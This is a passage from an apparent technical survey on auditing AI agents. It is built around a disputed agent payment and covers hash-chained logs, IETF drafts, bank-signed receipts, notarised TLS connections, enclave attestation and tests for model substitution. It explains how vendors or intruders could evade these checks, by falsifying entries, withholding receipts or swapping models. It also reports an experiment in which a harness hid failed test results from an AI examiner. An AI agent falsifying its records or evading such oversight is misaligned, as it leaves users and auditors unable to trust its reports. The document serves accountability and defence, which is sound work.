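*K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the key can compute. H is a one-way function, so anyone with the current key can calculate the next one but can't feasibly recover the previous one. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 finds key 500 and can forge entries from then on. To change entry 499, the intruder would need key 499, which no longer exists on the machine. The intruder could delete old entries but not create valid replacements. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property and called it forward integrity.

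Checking the tags requires the first key, and anyone who holds that key could also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) removes this problem with digital signatures. A checker can verify entries with a public key, which cannot produce new signatures.

Forward integrity protects much better against an intruder than against a dishonest vendor. It depends on the machine destroying its old keys, and a vendor could secretly keep copies. The firm could not confirm that the keys had been destroyed, just as Cloudflare could not confirm that Fina had destroyed its private keys. In a dispute with the vendor, the firm still needs a root that has left the vendor's control.

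### Agent Flight Recorder

In September 2026, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business combined most of these techniques in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores an event with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks on it
- any human approval, including the prompt the approver saw
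- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent used, with their hashes, and the environment in which it acted
- the versions of the code
- any delegation from another agent

The approval field could help with the firm's dispute, because it would show whether the bookkeeper's screen included the new account number. The researchers chose not to record the model's raw reasoning. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

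The recorder chains the events and, after every 100, builds a Merkle tree with root *M*ₜ. It then links that batch to the previous one:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two values before hashing them. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next link no longer matches the one before it. The recorder publishes only *R*ₜ and a pointer to the previous value on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. The contents of the events stay elsewhere, encrypted if the operator chooses.

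The recorder is designed to counter an attacker who takes over the agent's machine at some moment and then tries to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people. It protects entries made before that moment, as long as at least one safeguard survives: the published roots, the checkers' keys and monitoring systems, or an outside copy of the log. But a dishonest vendor has controlled the machine since before the first entry, so the recorder gives no assurance that any entry is true, only that the vendor has not changed it since publishing the root.

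The researchers tested each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The table shows how many of the ten attempts the checking software caught.

| Attack | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder entries | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Show a different history | 0 | 0 | 10 |

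The chain did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Plain logging detected nothing, and no configuration produced false alarms. These results confirm that the software works as designed, but the middle column may overstate detection. The tree detected edits because they no longer matched the hashes stored when the batch closed. A vendor that controlled those stored hashes could recompute them too, and without a published root nobody would notice.

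The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign its root. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices.

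The researchers also planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. When they looked for one specific safety check, a plain text search returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the labelled fields returned only the correct entry. This helps an investigator, but the benefit comes from organising the log well and has little to do with cryptography. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared their system only with very basic logging.

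The researchers think a blockchain is justified mainly when two organisations have not agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the roots. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one. Even with a blockchain, the parties need a reliable way to learn which published roots belong to the vendor. The firm and its vendor already have a contract, so they could name a third party in it, or the vendor could email the roots.

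An operator can also delay publishing. If it normally publishes every two minutes but stops for an hour, it has that hour to change recent entries. A network failure would look the same from outside. Somebody has to watch for such gaps, and the paper suggests paying people to do it from deposits that operators would lose if caught cheating.

### Proposals at the IETF

Anyone can submit a document called an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An individual draft is a proposal from its authors, not a standard, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It expires after six months unless the authors renew it.

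Four individual drafts on agent records are current in December 2026. Birkholz and colleagues, the 1F916 Protocol Project and Sharif each wrote one. The fourth, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), sets out a broader plan. Sharif's first version was due to expire in September, but Sharif published a second in August that runs until 19 February 2027.

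| Draft | Latest version | What it defines | Protection against later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | 31 August 2026 | A common format for messages, tool calls, results, reasoning and system events | Signature; can also go into a transparency log |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026 | Who should record what when an agent acts across several companies | Separate records; transparency logs |
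| The 1F916 Protocol Project | 12 August 2026 | A public log for each agent | Hash chain, signed roots and witnesses |
| Sharif | 19 August 2026 | A format for session logs, with hashes in place of most content | Hash chain; optional signatures |

The drafts solve different parts of the problem, so a vendor could combine them by writing its log in the format from Birkholz and colleagues and protecting it with witnesses like those of the 1F916 Protocol Project. The format alone leaves entries unsigned for long periods, because the software signs a record only at set checkpoints or when the conversation ends. If the firm's agent took an hour to pay ten invoices and the software signed the record only at the end, someone could alter the entry for the first payment during that hour without invalidating a signature.

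In their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz begin with the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. No single log can show which agent made the mistake, so the user needs records from all of them, with a shared identifier that links the steps. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore propose that the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records.

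The design also allows one company to take on several of these roles, or to store its own agent's records, although this means trusting that company more. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design does not protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or against operators who collude across all the roles. If one vendor supplied the agent, the log and the auditing service, it could follow much of the design and the firm would still have to trust it about as much as before.

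Adoption appears to be at an early stage. The 1F916 Protocol Project runs its system for a community of more than 600 AI agents, which is useful practice but very different from use by a commercial vendor that handles customers' payments.

### What an intact log leaves open

Suppose the vendor adopts all of this, and on day 90 the payment entry matches a root that the firm received on the day of the payment. The firm then knows that the vendor has not changed the entry since that root, but not whether the entry was true. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) relays Kelsey's own warning that the method fails if the machine is already untrustworthy when it writes an entry. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this problem with an agent. They made the harness write false entries, and their hash chain verified every one.

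Still, committing to the log early makes lying harder. On the day of the payment, the vendor may not know that anything has gone wrong, so it has little reason to falsify the entry. Once the firm complains, the vendor has a motive but can no longer change the entry unnoticed. If the approval entry in the 420,000 euro lawsuit had matched a root from the day of the payment, the firm could have ruled out the vendor inventing it after the complaint. But a bug, an intruder or a vendor that planned the fraud in advance could still have produced a false entry that day.

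An intact log can also be incomplete. Numbering the entries helps a little, because a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. But if the harness never records a second payment, that payment gets no number and leaves no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals. Its recorder can detect a missing batch, but not an action that never reached it.

The 1F916 Protocol Project proposes, as a partial remedy, that the keeper of the log immediately return a signed receipt to whoever submits an entry. If the entry never appears under a later root, the receipt is evidence that the keeper left it out. The firm could get a receipt for its own instruction to pay the ten invoices. But the vendor's harness submits the entries for the agent's later actions, so the vendor would be issuing those receipts to itself. Receipts from a bank or another outside service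 would help more.

### Hashes that outlive the data

A vendor can delete the content of a record and keep its hash. Birkholz and colleagues suggest this to respect privacy while keeping some ability to check the record later. The vendor might delete the text of the firm's session log after 30 days but keep the 32-byte hashes for years.

What the firm can prove on day 90 then depends on whether anyone has kept the content. If the log includes a hash of the invoice file and the firm still has that file, the firm can hash its copy and compare it with the logged hash. A match proves that the log refers to this exact file, so nobody has swapped the invoice since. The text the model received may no longer exist anywhere. Its hash shows that the vendor committed to some text on the day and prevents the vendor from passing off a different text later, but nobody can recover the text from the hash.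 Publishing the root on a blockchain does not preserve the text either, because the blockchain stores only the root.

Short or predictable content is an exception. If an entry contains only the hash of a bank account number, the firm can hash the account numbers of all its suppliers and look for a match. A stranger could try every possible number, since a ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values and a modern graphics card can hash them all in less than a minute. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and store the value with the content. Once the vendor deletes both, neither the firm nor a stranger can recover the content by guessing.

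Deletion can also break the chain if the deleted text was part of the entry. Sharif's format has a "tombstone", a record that replaces the deleted one and preserves the chain. The checker must then accept the old hash without recalculating it, and so can no longer confirm what the entry contained. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids the problem by chaining only a short record that contains a hash of the content, and storing the content separately.

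A vendor can erase encrypted content by destroying its key instead of finding every copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each event from its batch key. An operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the others. But destroying only an event's key does not erase the event, because the operator can derive that key again from the batch key. It can also derive the batch key again from the master secret, so an operator that keeps the master secret can still read what it says it has erased.

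Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering even a bare hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person.

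## Can outside witnesses record what an agent did?

An agent cannot pay an invoice without contacting a bank, and the bank is usually a separate company from the agent's vendor. If an outsider such as the bank signs a statement of what it and the agent sent each other, the firm has evidence that the vendor did not write.

Two proposals have an outside party record an agent's calls. In Sello (Figuera, May 2026), the service that receives the agent's call signs a receipt for it. In VET (Grigor and colleagues, December 2025), a separate notary takes part in the encrypted connection to the service and signs a commitment to what the connection carried, so the service doesn't need to change anything.

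### The token that carries the user's key

Sello receipts go onto a public log, so the service, here the bank, has to encrypt them. It uses the firm's public key, which anyone may know, and only the firm's private key can decrypt the result. But the bank may not know which firm is behind an agent's call. It can't safely ask the agent for the key, because a hijacked agent could supply an attacker's key, and the firm would be unable to read its own receipts.

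Figuera puts the firm's public key inside the authorisation token, the credential the agent shows to the bank. The token's issuer signs all of it, including the key and a list of acceptable logs. If the agent swaps the key, the signature no longer verifies and the bank rejects the token.

The firm then has to trust the token issuer, which could insert a different key and sign the token. If the vendor issues the tokens, it decides who can read the receipts. The firm is safer if it issues the tokens itself or uses an identity provider that the vendor does not control.

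### What the bank signs

When the agent sends a payment request, the bank checks the token and makes or refuses the payment. The bank then writes a short description of the action, encrypts it to the firm's key, signs the result with its own key and sends this receipt to one of the logs. The log returns a proof that it has included the receipt.

| Field | Content for the payment | Who can read it |
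|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A value derived from the token's hash | The firm |
| Action type | A tool call | The firm |
| Input hash | Hash of the payment request | The firm |
| Output hash | Hash of the bank's reply | The firm |
| Result | Success, error or denied | The firm |
| Time | The time on the bank's clock | The firm |
| Optional fields | Anything the bank adds | The firm |
| Key identifier | Which service's key signed the receipt | Anyone |
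| Token reference | Hash of the token | Anyone |
| Log address | Where the bank published the receipt | Anyone |

The readable part also includes the signature algorithm and protocol version. Outsiders cannot see the amount, but they can see that the same token was used at a particular bank several times that morning.

The receipt contains hashes of the request and reply rather than their text. This keeps it at 467 bytes in Figuera's tests, but it also means the firm cannot read the account number from the standard fields. To use the hash, the firm needs the exact request that the bank received. The bank statement shows the account and amount, but the request probably had other fields too, so the firm may still depend on the vendor's session log to get them.

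The bank could avoid this by putting the account number and amount in the optional fields. The encryption would hide them from everyone except the firm.

### The user's checks

To read its receipts, the firm goes through eight steps:

1. It hashes the token to get the token reference.
2. It asks each log it trusts for receipts with that reference.
3. It checks that each receipt names the log that returned it.
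4. It checks the proof of inclusion against a root that the log's witnesses have signed.
5. It looks up the bank's public key in a registry.
6. It checks the bank's signature.
7. It decrypts the receipt with its private key.
8. It reads the description of the action.

The firm also has to trust the registry's operator, which could list its own key under the bank's name and sign false receipts that pass every check. The current registry is a signed file, which Figuera calls a stopgap and suggests replacing with an established identity system.

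The registry also lists revoked keys. Suppose a thief steals the bank's signing key on 1 March and the bank revokes it from 5 March. The thief could date a false receipt 20 February, but the log adds its own time when the receipt arrives. The firm uses the log's time and rejects anything signed with that key and logged from 5 March onwards. It would still accept false receipts logged before 5 March.

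The cryptography is fast. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. In batches of 1,000, verification averaged 0.32 milliseconds per receipt, so Figuera estimates that a user could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These tests used a mock log inside the same program, so they exclude network delay and the time a real log takes to include an entry. Those delays need not slow payments, because a bank could submit receipts in the background after answering the agent.

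### Missing and withheld receipts

An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt. If the agent forwards the firm's invoices through a mail provider that does not use Sello, the firm sees the same empty list it would see if the agent had done nothing. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it Sello's most fundamental limitation. The vendor's internal steps, such as converting an invoice to text or building a prompt, also produce no receipts.

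A vendor could also hide payments by using a second token. The firm searches by the hash of a token it knows, so it would miss receipts for any other token. Even an honest vendor would have to give the firm a copy of every token its software obtained or renewed.

A receipt can also exist without reaching the firm. A log that holds twenty matching receipts could return ten, and each of the ten would pass every check. This could happen by accident, because Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, does not index arbitrary header fields and so may not support searches by token reference. Figuera suggests three remedies:

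- The log signs a statement that its answer includes every match up to a certain log size.
- The user downloads the log and searches it directly.
- Services send each receipt to several independent logs, so that all of them would have to withhold it.

The first version of Sello does not guarantee a complete set of receipts. To detect suppressed receipts, Figuera sketches a system in which chosen services regularly send the user a signed signal, or heartbeat, whether or not the agent has called them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that somebody is blocking messages. But the system wouldn't reveal calls to services outside it, and the operator might be able to block the heartbeats too.

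Payments are an unusually easy case because every payment from the firm's account has to pass through its bank. The firm can look for a receipt for each payment on its statement. Zhao recommends doing this kind of comparison regularly, and in both directions, for any important action. But this comparison requires a point that the action cannot bypass. A company could force its agent's outgoing email through one gateway, but a hosted agent with a web browser can reach thousands of sites, and only the vendor controls its network.

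A receipt is useful even to a firm that already gets a bank statement, mainly because it links the payment to the agent's token. The statement may make it look as if the bookkeeper paid.

### Colluding services and lost keys

Sello's security depends on at least one service being honest. If the bank signs a false receipt to help the vendor, nothing in that receipt reveals it. Figuera hopes to catch such cases by comparing services, since a real action involving three services should produce three receipts. This works better for a travel booking, which might involve an airline, a hotel and a card company, than for a bank transfer that only one bank handles.

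Sometimes the service and the vendor are the same company. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, can read mail and files that Microsoft also stores. A receipt from Microsoft's mail service would help a firm detect a faulty agent, but it wouldn't be independent evidence if the firm suspected Microsoft itself.

A service could also sign the same event twice. Sello treats receipts as copies if they agree on the service, token, action type, both hashes and the time to the nearest second. A bank that signed the same payment request again three seconds later would therefore appear to have received two requests. The firm could check its statement to see whether it had paid twice.

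If the firm loses its private key, nobody can decrypt its past receipts, and Sello provides no recovery. To use a receipt in a dispute after ninety days, the firm must still have the private key, the token and the original request.

### Why would a bank sign receipts?

No services had adopted Sello when Figuera published it, and Figuera concedes that they had no reason to. A bank, for example, would have to write and maintain new software, and the receipts could become evidence against it. Sello offers a Python package for services, but as of November 2026 the latest version was from June.

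Figuera suggests that regulation could create demand and points to the logging rules in the EU's AI Act. But those rules cover companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems, and a bank does neither merely by receiving a call from a customer's agent. Payment networks could be more effective if they refused to settle an agent's transactions without a receipt. Some customers might also pay more for services that issue receipts.

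Most of the seven similar systems that Figuera surveyed avoid the adoption problem by having the agent's operator sign the receipts, but this leaves them without an independent witness. Signet, an open-source project, lets the receiving server add its own signature but does not publish the receipts to a public log.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a way to make services into witnesses without asking them to issue anything. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs each request. It also keeps a hash-chained log of what it signs and includes the latest hash in every request. If the agent contacts its storage company at 10:13 and the bank at 10:14, each receives a hash that covers the log up to that moment. If the companies keep these requests, comparing them with the log will reveal any later change to the entries they cover.

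The authenticator can also ask a person to sign their approval of a risky action on their phone. The signature covers that exact action, so the agent cannot reuse it for another payment. This would help establish whether the bookkeeper approved the wrong account. However, the bookkeeper would read a summary produced by the authenticator, and a vendor that controlled the authenticator might be able to show a misleading one. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

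A firm can get some of this protection now if its bank requires the bookkeeper to approve each payment in the bank's app, which shows the account and amount. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of why it matters where an approval is recorded. An agent's chat window logs that a person confirmed an email, but the separate server that records approvals has no approval for it. The email therefore violates company policy, which requires an approval on that server.

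### Notarised connections

VET does not need the bank's cooperation. It relies on a method for proving what passed over TLS, the encryption behind secure websites.

An ordinary saved copy of a TLS connection proves nothing to an outsider. Both ends of the connection share the secret key that authenticates the data, so the vendor's software could write any reply and authenticate it as if the bank had sent it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a copy to a screenshot of a bank balance and explains that a witness has to take part while the connection is open.

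TLSNotary, an open-source project from a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation, provides the software that Grigor and colleagues used. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent's software and a notary open the connection together, in such a way that neither can complete it alone.
2. The software sends its request and receives the reply. The notary helps with the encryption but cannot read the text.
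3. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which fixes its content without revealing it.
4. The software can later disclose parts of the transcript, and a checker can confirm that they match the commitment.

The bank or model company sees an ordinary connection, according to TLSNotary's *Introduction*. The agent's software can hide a password or access key while disclosing the rest of the exchange. TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, so it cannot notarise a connection to a service that requires the newer TLS 1.3.

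VET adds what Grigor and colleagues call an Agent Identity Document, which lists the model, the outside tools and the notary's public key, along with hashes of the code that builds each request and reads each reply. A checker verifies the notary's signature, confirms that the request and reply fit that code, and looks for the claimed output in the reply. If the model returned the supplier's correct account number, ending in 4471, and the company running the agent changed it to one ending in 9038, the company could not produce a valid proof that the model had chosen 9038.

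The notary could collude with the company to fabricate an entire connection. A user can guard against this by requiring signatures from several independent notaries. The firm could also act as the notary if it had a machine online whenever the agent ran. The firm could then trust the record, but a court or insurer would have to trust the firm.

### The cost of notarising a long conversation

Grigor and colleagues measured how long five models took to answer a 500-byte message with about a kilobyte of text. They repeated the notarised exchange for 32 rounds.

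| Model | Direct call | Notarised, round 1 | Notarised, round 32 | Round 32 compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,180 ms | 3,300 ms | 7,300 ms | 3.35 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 ms | 2,460 ms | 6,610 ms | 3.67 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,590 ms | 5,340 ms | 8,860 ms | 1.93 times |
| Mistral 3B | 753 ms | 1,330 ms | 5,940 ms | 7.89 times |
| Mistral 8B | 901 ms | 1,590 ms | 6,030 ms | 6.70 times |

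The paper reports that notarisation takes "typically under 3×" as long as a direct call. Every model is below 3× in round 1, but by round 32 only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still is. The delay grows because each request contains the whole conversation so far, and the time joint encryption takes depends on how much text the connection carries.

The average slowdown was smaller than the headline figure. The whole 32-round session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 short direct calls. The ratios for round 32 may also be somewhat too high, because Grigor and colleagues compared a notarised call carrying a long conversation with a direct call carrying only one message. On the other hand, the round 1 times appear to leave out the time taken to open the first notarised connection, which was about 1.5 seconds.

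If the firm's agent made thirty similar calls to pay its ten invoices, notarisation would add a little over a minute, which would hardly matter for a task that runs in the background. But a real agent would probably send much longer messages. By round 32 of the test, each request was about 47 kilobytes, and the researchers' own notary could handle at most 64 kilobytes in each direction. An agent with long standing instructions, many tool definitions and a few converted invoices could reach that limit with its first request.

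The software has improved since then, and TLSNotary released its first beta version on 14 November 2026. It also has a mode in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) found this mode about ten times faster on real connections. However, TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* explains that an attacker who can redirect the notary's connection to a fake server can deceive the notary.

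Speed still matters to companies that use this method. Peer, an app for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, used notarised connections to check payments but recently moved the checks to trusted hardware. The move cut the time per check from about thirty seconds to less than one, according to TLSNotary, which would have preferred Peer to keep using notarised connections.

### When one vendor runs both the agent and the model

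VET protects the user from the company that runs the agent's software. It assumes that the model service and the other outside services behave correctly, and it does not address collusion between them and that company.

Suppose a start-up sells the payment agent and gets its model from Anthropic. The start-up runs the harness, so it could change the model's output and blame the model for the wrong account. With a notarised connection, the firm could ask for the proof and see what Anthropic's server returned. The proof would also contain the exact text the start-up sent to the model, which is among the most useful evidence in a dispute.

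With Managed Agents, Anthropic runs both the harness and the model, so a notary between them would be watching two parts of the same company. Anthropic's server could send altered text over the connection as the model's output, and an honest notary would sign for it. The signature would be valid, but the firm would still have to trust Anthropic that the model had produced that text. Checking which model ran and what it computed requires other methods, such as trusted hardware.

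The notary's signature would still stop Anthropic from changing its account later, as would a log root sent to the firm on the day of the payment. Anthropic could also have its connection to the bank notarised. Because the bank is a separate company, the notarised transcript would be independent evidence of what the agent's software sent and what the bank replied.

Even when the model comes from another company, a notarised call shows only what the harness told the model. Dai and colleagues tested this by having a harness change failed software test results to passes before the model saw them. Their log of the model's traffic contained the false results and misled an AI examiner. A separate record of how each program had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. Similarly, a dishonest start-up could change the account number in the invoice before sending the text to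 the model. To catch this, the firm would have to compare the notarised text with its own copy of the invoice.

VET also does not stop the start-up from choosing which proofs to show. The start-up could run the same step several times, get a valid proof each time, and disclose only the output it preferred. A checker cannot tell a new proof from one the start-up has reused. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trusted timestamps to prevent this reuse.

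### The tenth invoice with witnesses

Suppose the start-up runs the agent, other companies run the model, storage and bank, and all of those companies take part. The invoice shows the account ending in 4471, but the 4,200 euros went to the one ending in 9038.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage company's receipt | Somebody used the agent's token to fetch a file with this hash | What the harness did with the file |
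| Notarised call to the model | The text sent to the model company and the output it returned | Whether the company ran the right model correctly |
| Bank's receipt | A request with this hash reached the bank under the agent's token | Who sent the request, and why |
| Notarised connection to the bank | The exact request and the bank's reply | Why the software sent that request |

The firm no longer needs to rely on the start-up's log to trace where the account number changed. If the model received 4471 and returned 9038, for example, the firm can search the notarised text for a planted instruction.

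With a fully hosted agent, the firm has much less evidence from outside witnesses. If one vendor runs both the harness and the model, only the storage company and the bank are independent. Their records show that an invoice with the right account went in and a payment to the wrong account came out. For everything in between, the firm still has only the vendor's record.

The bank's receipt does not identify the sender either. If an intruder stole the token from the vendor's vault and sent a payment directly, the receipt would carry the same token reference as a receipt for the agent's own payment. The bank could also record the internet address or software that made the request, but a request from an intruder inside the vendor's systems might look exactly like the agent's. The hardware-held keys that Ganesan proposes would stop a thief from using a stolen credential on another machine. But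 an intruder who controlled the harness could still get the authenticator to sign any payment that was within the agent's permissions and needed no separate approval.

*PCM* (2026), a proposal for signed messages between agents, describes similar limits on what its own records can prove. A compromised agent can send any request its permissions allow, and a signed record of a call cannot show whether the call was later undone. If the bank reversed the 4,200 euro payment the next day, the original receipt would still be valid. The firm would have to check its current bank statement to see whether the money had come back.

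## Can a user verify which model and code ran?

Suppose a notarised connection has proved what the payment agent and the model company sent each other. The text sent to the model contains the supplier's account, ending in 4471, and the reply contains one ending in 9038. The company could still have produced that reply in several ways. The model the firm was paying for may have misread the number. The company may have used a cheaper model that makes this mistake more often. Or it may have added an instruction after the text arrived, or changed the number before sending the reply.

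A user can't identify which program ran from the input and output alone, because many programs could produce the same output from that input. This matters if the firm tried the agent on a hundred old invoices before letting it pay real ones, since those trials don't show how a model the firm never tried would behave. Vendors also have a motive to swap in smaller models, which cost less to run. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that found a meaningful number of false model claims among unofficial resellers.

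### What the hardware measures

A log or a policy check that runs as ordinary software is only as trustworthy as its operator, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out. Many recent processors therefore have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or modify. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how an outsider can learn which software is inside. In outline:

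1. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The user's software sends the enclave a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
3. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the enclave's public key. The signature traces back to the chip maker.
4. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a published build.
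5. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only this enclave can read it.

The comparison shows the user which code is running, but not whether that code is any good. To find that out, someone has to read the source and rebuild it to confirm that it produces the same measurement.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers this kind of service. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lists what the hardware measures: the firmware, the operating system kernel, the model-serving software and its policy, and the graphics processor's firmware and driver. On machines with AMD processors, a program on the customer's side checks the evidence, with help from NVIDIA for the graphics processor. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks it and issues a token valid for a few minutes. Cohere supplies the customer-side program, so a customer who never inspects it still relies on Cohere to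 check the evidence honestly.

That list does not include the model's weights, the numbers that distinguish one model from another. They are hard to add because a server normally loads them from disk after the enclave has started and the processor has finished measuring. Tinfoil (2026), which hosts models in enclaves, solves this with a Merkle tree. It splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks, about 34 million for a 140-gigabyte model, and computes a single 32-byte root from them. It puts the root in the startup settings, which the processor measures. The kernel then checks every block it reads against the root and rejects any that don't match. Loading takes about 80% longer, but the model then runs at full speed.

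Anyone can download a public model's weights and recompute the root. If the weights are secret, users can confirm only that they are getting the same weights as before. This check wouldn't reveal that the vendor had used a weaker model from the first day, because the root would never change.

Even here, the measurement does not cover customers' own storage volumes. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* classes these as data rather than code, and says someone could restore an older copy of one. If a payment agent kept its list of approved suppliers on such a volume, someone could bring back last month's list without changing the measurement.

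### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or a Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements appear in a public, append-only log. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of entering it in the log, so that researchers can inspect it. A request could therefore run on software that outsiders cannot inspect for up to 90 days, but Apple could not remove the log entry in the meantime without detection.

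Apple designs the chips that the original service runs on, publishes the software and keeps the log. Outsiders do some of the checking. Researchers can examine the images, an observer from another company watches the servers being prepared, and Apple (2025) published a report by the auditors Ernst & Young on its controls over that preparation.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its heaviest work, including tasks in which an agent uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires attestations from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so a single dishonest chip maker would not be enough to defeat the check. Apple still approves all the software. InfoQ (2026) describes the extension as a preview that runs alongside the original service.

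Apple built the service to delete each request after returning the answer, and left out general-purpose logging. This is a drawback for the firm because, although it could establish which software had handled its tenth invoice, the service would keep no data for reconstructing what happened.

| Service | What the user can check | What stays open | Who becomes the trust root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | All code on the server | What was in a past request | Apple; on Google's machines, also the makers of their security hardware |
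| Cohere's encrypted service | Firmware, kernel, serving software, graphics driver | Whether the code behaves well | AMD or Intel; NVIDIA; whoever reviews and rebuilds the source |
| Tinfoil | Firmware, kernel, configuration, weights | Contents of customers' storage volumes | AMD or Intel; NVIDIA; whoever reviews and rebuilds the source |

### Attesting an agent

A vendor could put the whole harness in an enclave, including the part that writes the log. Altering the harness to falsify its log would then change the enclave's measurement. A hash chain cannot reveal such an alteration. The user would need to compare the measurement with that of a published, reviewed version of the harness.

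Many vendors would rather keep their agent's code secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that attestation can then show that some code ran correctly, but not that the code has any particular property the user cares about. It suggests having a language model inside an enclave inspect the secret code and issue a score tied to the code's hash. The user would then depend on that model to spot any problems.

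*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes a narrower guarantee. An open-source guardrail, a program that screens what an agent does, goes into the enclave first, and the processor measures it. The developer loads its own agent later and keeps it secret. The signed document also covers a hash of the input and the response, so a user can keep it as evidence about that exchange. If the firm's vendor used this design, the firm could prove that a payment check had run on the tenth invoice, but not which agent had chosen the account.

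The firm would have to save such a document at the time. An attestation from day 90 describes the machine on day 90, and by then the vendor may have replaced the software several times. Cohere includes a certificate with every response, and a customer could store the two together.

Running a model in an enclave slows it only modestly. Cai, Shi and colleagues tested a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), and the enclave reduced output speed by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. The larger worry is that researchers have published physical attacks that extract secret keys from protected hardware, and a vendor has physical access to its own servers. NVIDIA's stated protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

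### Testing the answers

If the vendor offers no attestation, the user can still send prompts and compare the answers with those of a reference model. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to several models 500 times each. The models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A vendor can also defeat this test by using the system prompt to tell the model to claim another name.

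Cai and colleagues then tried to distinguish four models from their quantised copies. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run and changes its answers only slightly. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version and tested them on another 1,000. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. The same method had earlier told different models apart about 98% of the time.

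A second test compared the full distribution of answers to 25 prompts. It sometimes detected the substitution when all of a large model's answers came from the compressed copy. When only 20% did, it flagged the vendor about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it caught fewer than one in five cases even when every answer was substituted.

A model picks each token partly at random, so even two batches of answers from the same model differ, which makes a substitution harder to detect. Honest vendors also run the same model with different randomness settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. A test strict enough to catch a small substitution may also flag these vendors, and loosening it to accept them may let the substitution through.

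*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate the two. It relies on the idea that a vendor's settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own computer and scores how surprising that model finds each answer:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσ²ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. *H*ₜ is the average surprise under the model's probabilities at that point, and σ²ₜ is the variance of the surprise. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

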